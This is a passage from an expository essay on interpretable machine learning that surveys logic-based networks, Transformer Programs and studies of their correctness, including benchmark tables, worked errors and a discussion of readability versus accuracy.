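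The last column of the table shows a way around this. After each stage, the method gives the predicates that the imperfect program invented to a new DLM as extra inputs. When trained with rewards alone, the method still did badly on path finding, earning 0.319 with 10 nodes and 0.004 with 50. It worked when the DLM instead learned to copy the moves of a good agent, which could be the unreadable version of the same network. On the blocks world with 50 blocks, the readable program did best. At Dong and colleagues' penalty of 0.01 per move, its lead over the NLM equals about eight moves, though this compares only the best runs.

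The programs vary in length. For grandparents, the paper prints seven lines, some of which repeat each other, and then simplifies them to three. With the arguments in the order used earlier, where son(x,y) means that x is a son of y, the result is:

```
child(x,y)        ← son(x,y) or daughter(x,y)
between(x,y,z)    ← child(z,x) and child(y,z)
grandparent(x,y)  ← there is a z with between(x,y,z)
```

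Anyone can check this rule, and the argument covers families of every size as long as the data list every child as a son or daughter. No one has made such an argument for a trained NLM. But people removed the repetition from this rule and chose its names. Without names, even short programs take some effort to read. The program for "has a father" has nine lines and also refers to mothers, which the definition doesn't need. Tests on Dong and colleagues' random families probably couldn't show whether the reference to mothers matters, but a reader could work it out from the program.

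The program for "uncle" has 14 lines. The paper doesn't print the learned blocks-world program, which came from a stack of four DLMs with eight layers each, but it does print a human expert's 23-line program for the same task. Each line of a learned program is easy to read because each predicate combines only two others. Understanding how up to 32 layers of predicates work together is harder.

### Transformers that turn into Python

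*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) applied the same idea to Transformers. An ordinary attention head mixes information from many positions and adds the result to vectors that other heads also change. A Transformer Program stores information in separate named variables, and each head reads only three of them, as query, key and value. A learned table pairs each possible query value with one key value. Some heads then find the nearest position with a matching key and copy its value into a new variable, while others count the matches. Each MLP becomes a lookup table with two inputs.

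As in a DLM, the choices start as mixtures of options and become discrete during training. A script then converts the trained network into Python. In its last step, the program still adds up learned scores for each possible answer and picks the highest, so part of the decision depends on a table of weights.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven small tasks, with inputs of at most 16 symbols for the two bracket-matching tasks and 8 for the others. The programs got more than 99% of symbols right on five tasks, 98.4% on "double histogram" (counting how many different symbols occur equally often), and 75.7% on ranking symbols by frequency. On a practical task, finding names in news articles, a Transformer Program scored 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary Transformer and 66.2 for a simple word list.

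Ordinary Transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the small tasks. The gap grew with longer inputs and more symbols, and exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks, so they attribute the gap mainly to training not finding one.

One of the programs for sorting has about 300 lines, not counting the final scores. One of its heads looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. Reading the program thus reveals a rule of thumb for short lists of a few symbols rather than a general sorting method. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that learned programs can be complicated and unintuitive.

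Building more knowledge into the network can help. Menon and Beloglazov, in *Modular Counts, Smarter Programs*, gave the network a running count of how often each symbol had occurred. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 98.1% on double histograms with up to 16 symbols drawn from a larger set, but only from 54.1% to 57.1% on frequency ranking. Adding a second counting module lowered accuracy on the original double-histogram task from 99.9% to 82.2%. They used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

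### Readable programs that are wrong

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (October 2026), Lee, Oozeer and Quirke tested whether such programs are correct. They trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and counted an answer as right only if every symbol in it was right. They then improved the training for several tasks and searched the final versions for errors, either with a logical solver or by running every input up to a certain length.

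| Task | Correct symbols | Fully correct answers | Fully correct after improvements | Error found in final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Double histogram | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% | No |
| Reversing a list | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.4% | 95.8% | 96.5% | Yes |
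| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% | 76.3% | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% | 84.2% | Yes |

These are the best models for each task. The 57.6% for frequency ranking isn't directly comparable with the 16.5% because it comes from the network before its choices hardened, and from a test with more ties.

The histogram task shows that a program can pass a random test and still be wrong, and that reading its code can reveal why. The program must output how often each symbol occurs in a list of up to seven symbols. It scored 100% on a random test, but when the input was seven 4s, it output six. With six possible symbols, only one in 46,656 random lists of seven has the same symbol throughout, so a random test will usually miss this case. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its table of possible answers stopped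 at six because no training example had seven as an answer.

Lee and colleagues added examples with counts of six and seven and trained five new networks. All five gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs. This amounts to a proof for lists of up to seven of these symbols, but not for lists of eight.

Reading the program was much less useful for frequency ranking, where it has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second symbol to the program's count of 4s. Without that count, 3 scored 15.894 and 4 scored 15.797. The program had correctly counted four 4s, but the count lowered the score of 3 by 8.584 and that of 4 by only 1.445, which put 4 ahead. This explains one mistake, but Lee and colleagues could not recover the ranking method as a whole.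 The retrained program still got the same list wrong, answering 4, 1, 1.

The programs were also hard for a solver to check, even as explicit code. For double histograms, the solver needed about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, counting a start marker. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on every input instead. That works for a small task, but a Sudoku's 81 cells would allow far too many inputs. None of these studies attempted Sudoku.

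Hardening the networks' soft choices into discrete ones caused the largest drops in accuracy. On addition, one network got 90.5% of answers fully right with soft choices, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right. On double histograms, all five networks exceeded 99.89% accuracy during training, but only one still scored 100% as a program, and the worst fell to 32%.

### Rules for tables of data

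Many practical datasets are tables, with one row per patient or machine, and don't involve relations between objects. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, designed a readable network for such data. Its "and" units can use any number of inputs. Each input c has a weight w between −1 and 1, which represents how confident the network is that the rule needs c (if positive) or needs c to be absent (if negative). If all the weights are positive and the data are complete, the unit computes:

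```
and = product over all inputs of ( 1 − w·(1 − c) )
```

An input with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and so has no effect, while an input with weight 1 contributes c itself, so the rule requires it. Another term accounts for relevant facts missing from the table. For example, if the data don't include colour, a rule for "green ball" can include a learned estimate of how often balls are green.

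The network learned the rules for winning tic-tac-toe from only finished boards and whether × had won. Perreault and colleagues also report that its rules are shorter and more readable than those of an earlier network of this type. But the rules refer to particular columns of the table and have no variables for objects. The network therefore has to learn each of the eight winning lines separately, and what it learns about one row doesn't carry over to another, or to a larger board.

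### Readable models or stronger ones?

Perreault and colleagues argue that in fields such as medicine and law, a prediction is useful only with an explanation of how the system reached it. The histogram repair supports a more practical argument, that people can fix a fault properly once they see its cause. Where a short rule exists, as for grandparents, a DLM provides it without losing accuracy.

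The argument against restricted networks is that they often fail at the task itself. An addition program that gets a quarter of its sums wrong is of little use, even if people can read it. For puzzles such as Sudoku, users can also check each answer, so they can safely use a stronger network even if nobody understands it.

I find neither argument decisive for every task, but the choice is less stark than it looks.

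A DLM produced the readable path-finding and blocks-world programs by copying an agent that was already good and didn't have to be readable. Similarly, the language model in *ALBI* proposes rules for an interpreter to test. In both cases an opaque system does the searching, and people only have to check the resulting program. That program can still be too long to read, and a DLM that copies its teacher's moves may also copy the teacher's mistakes.
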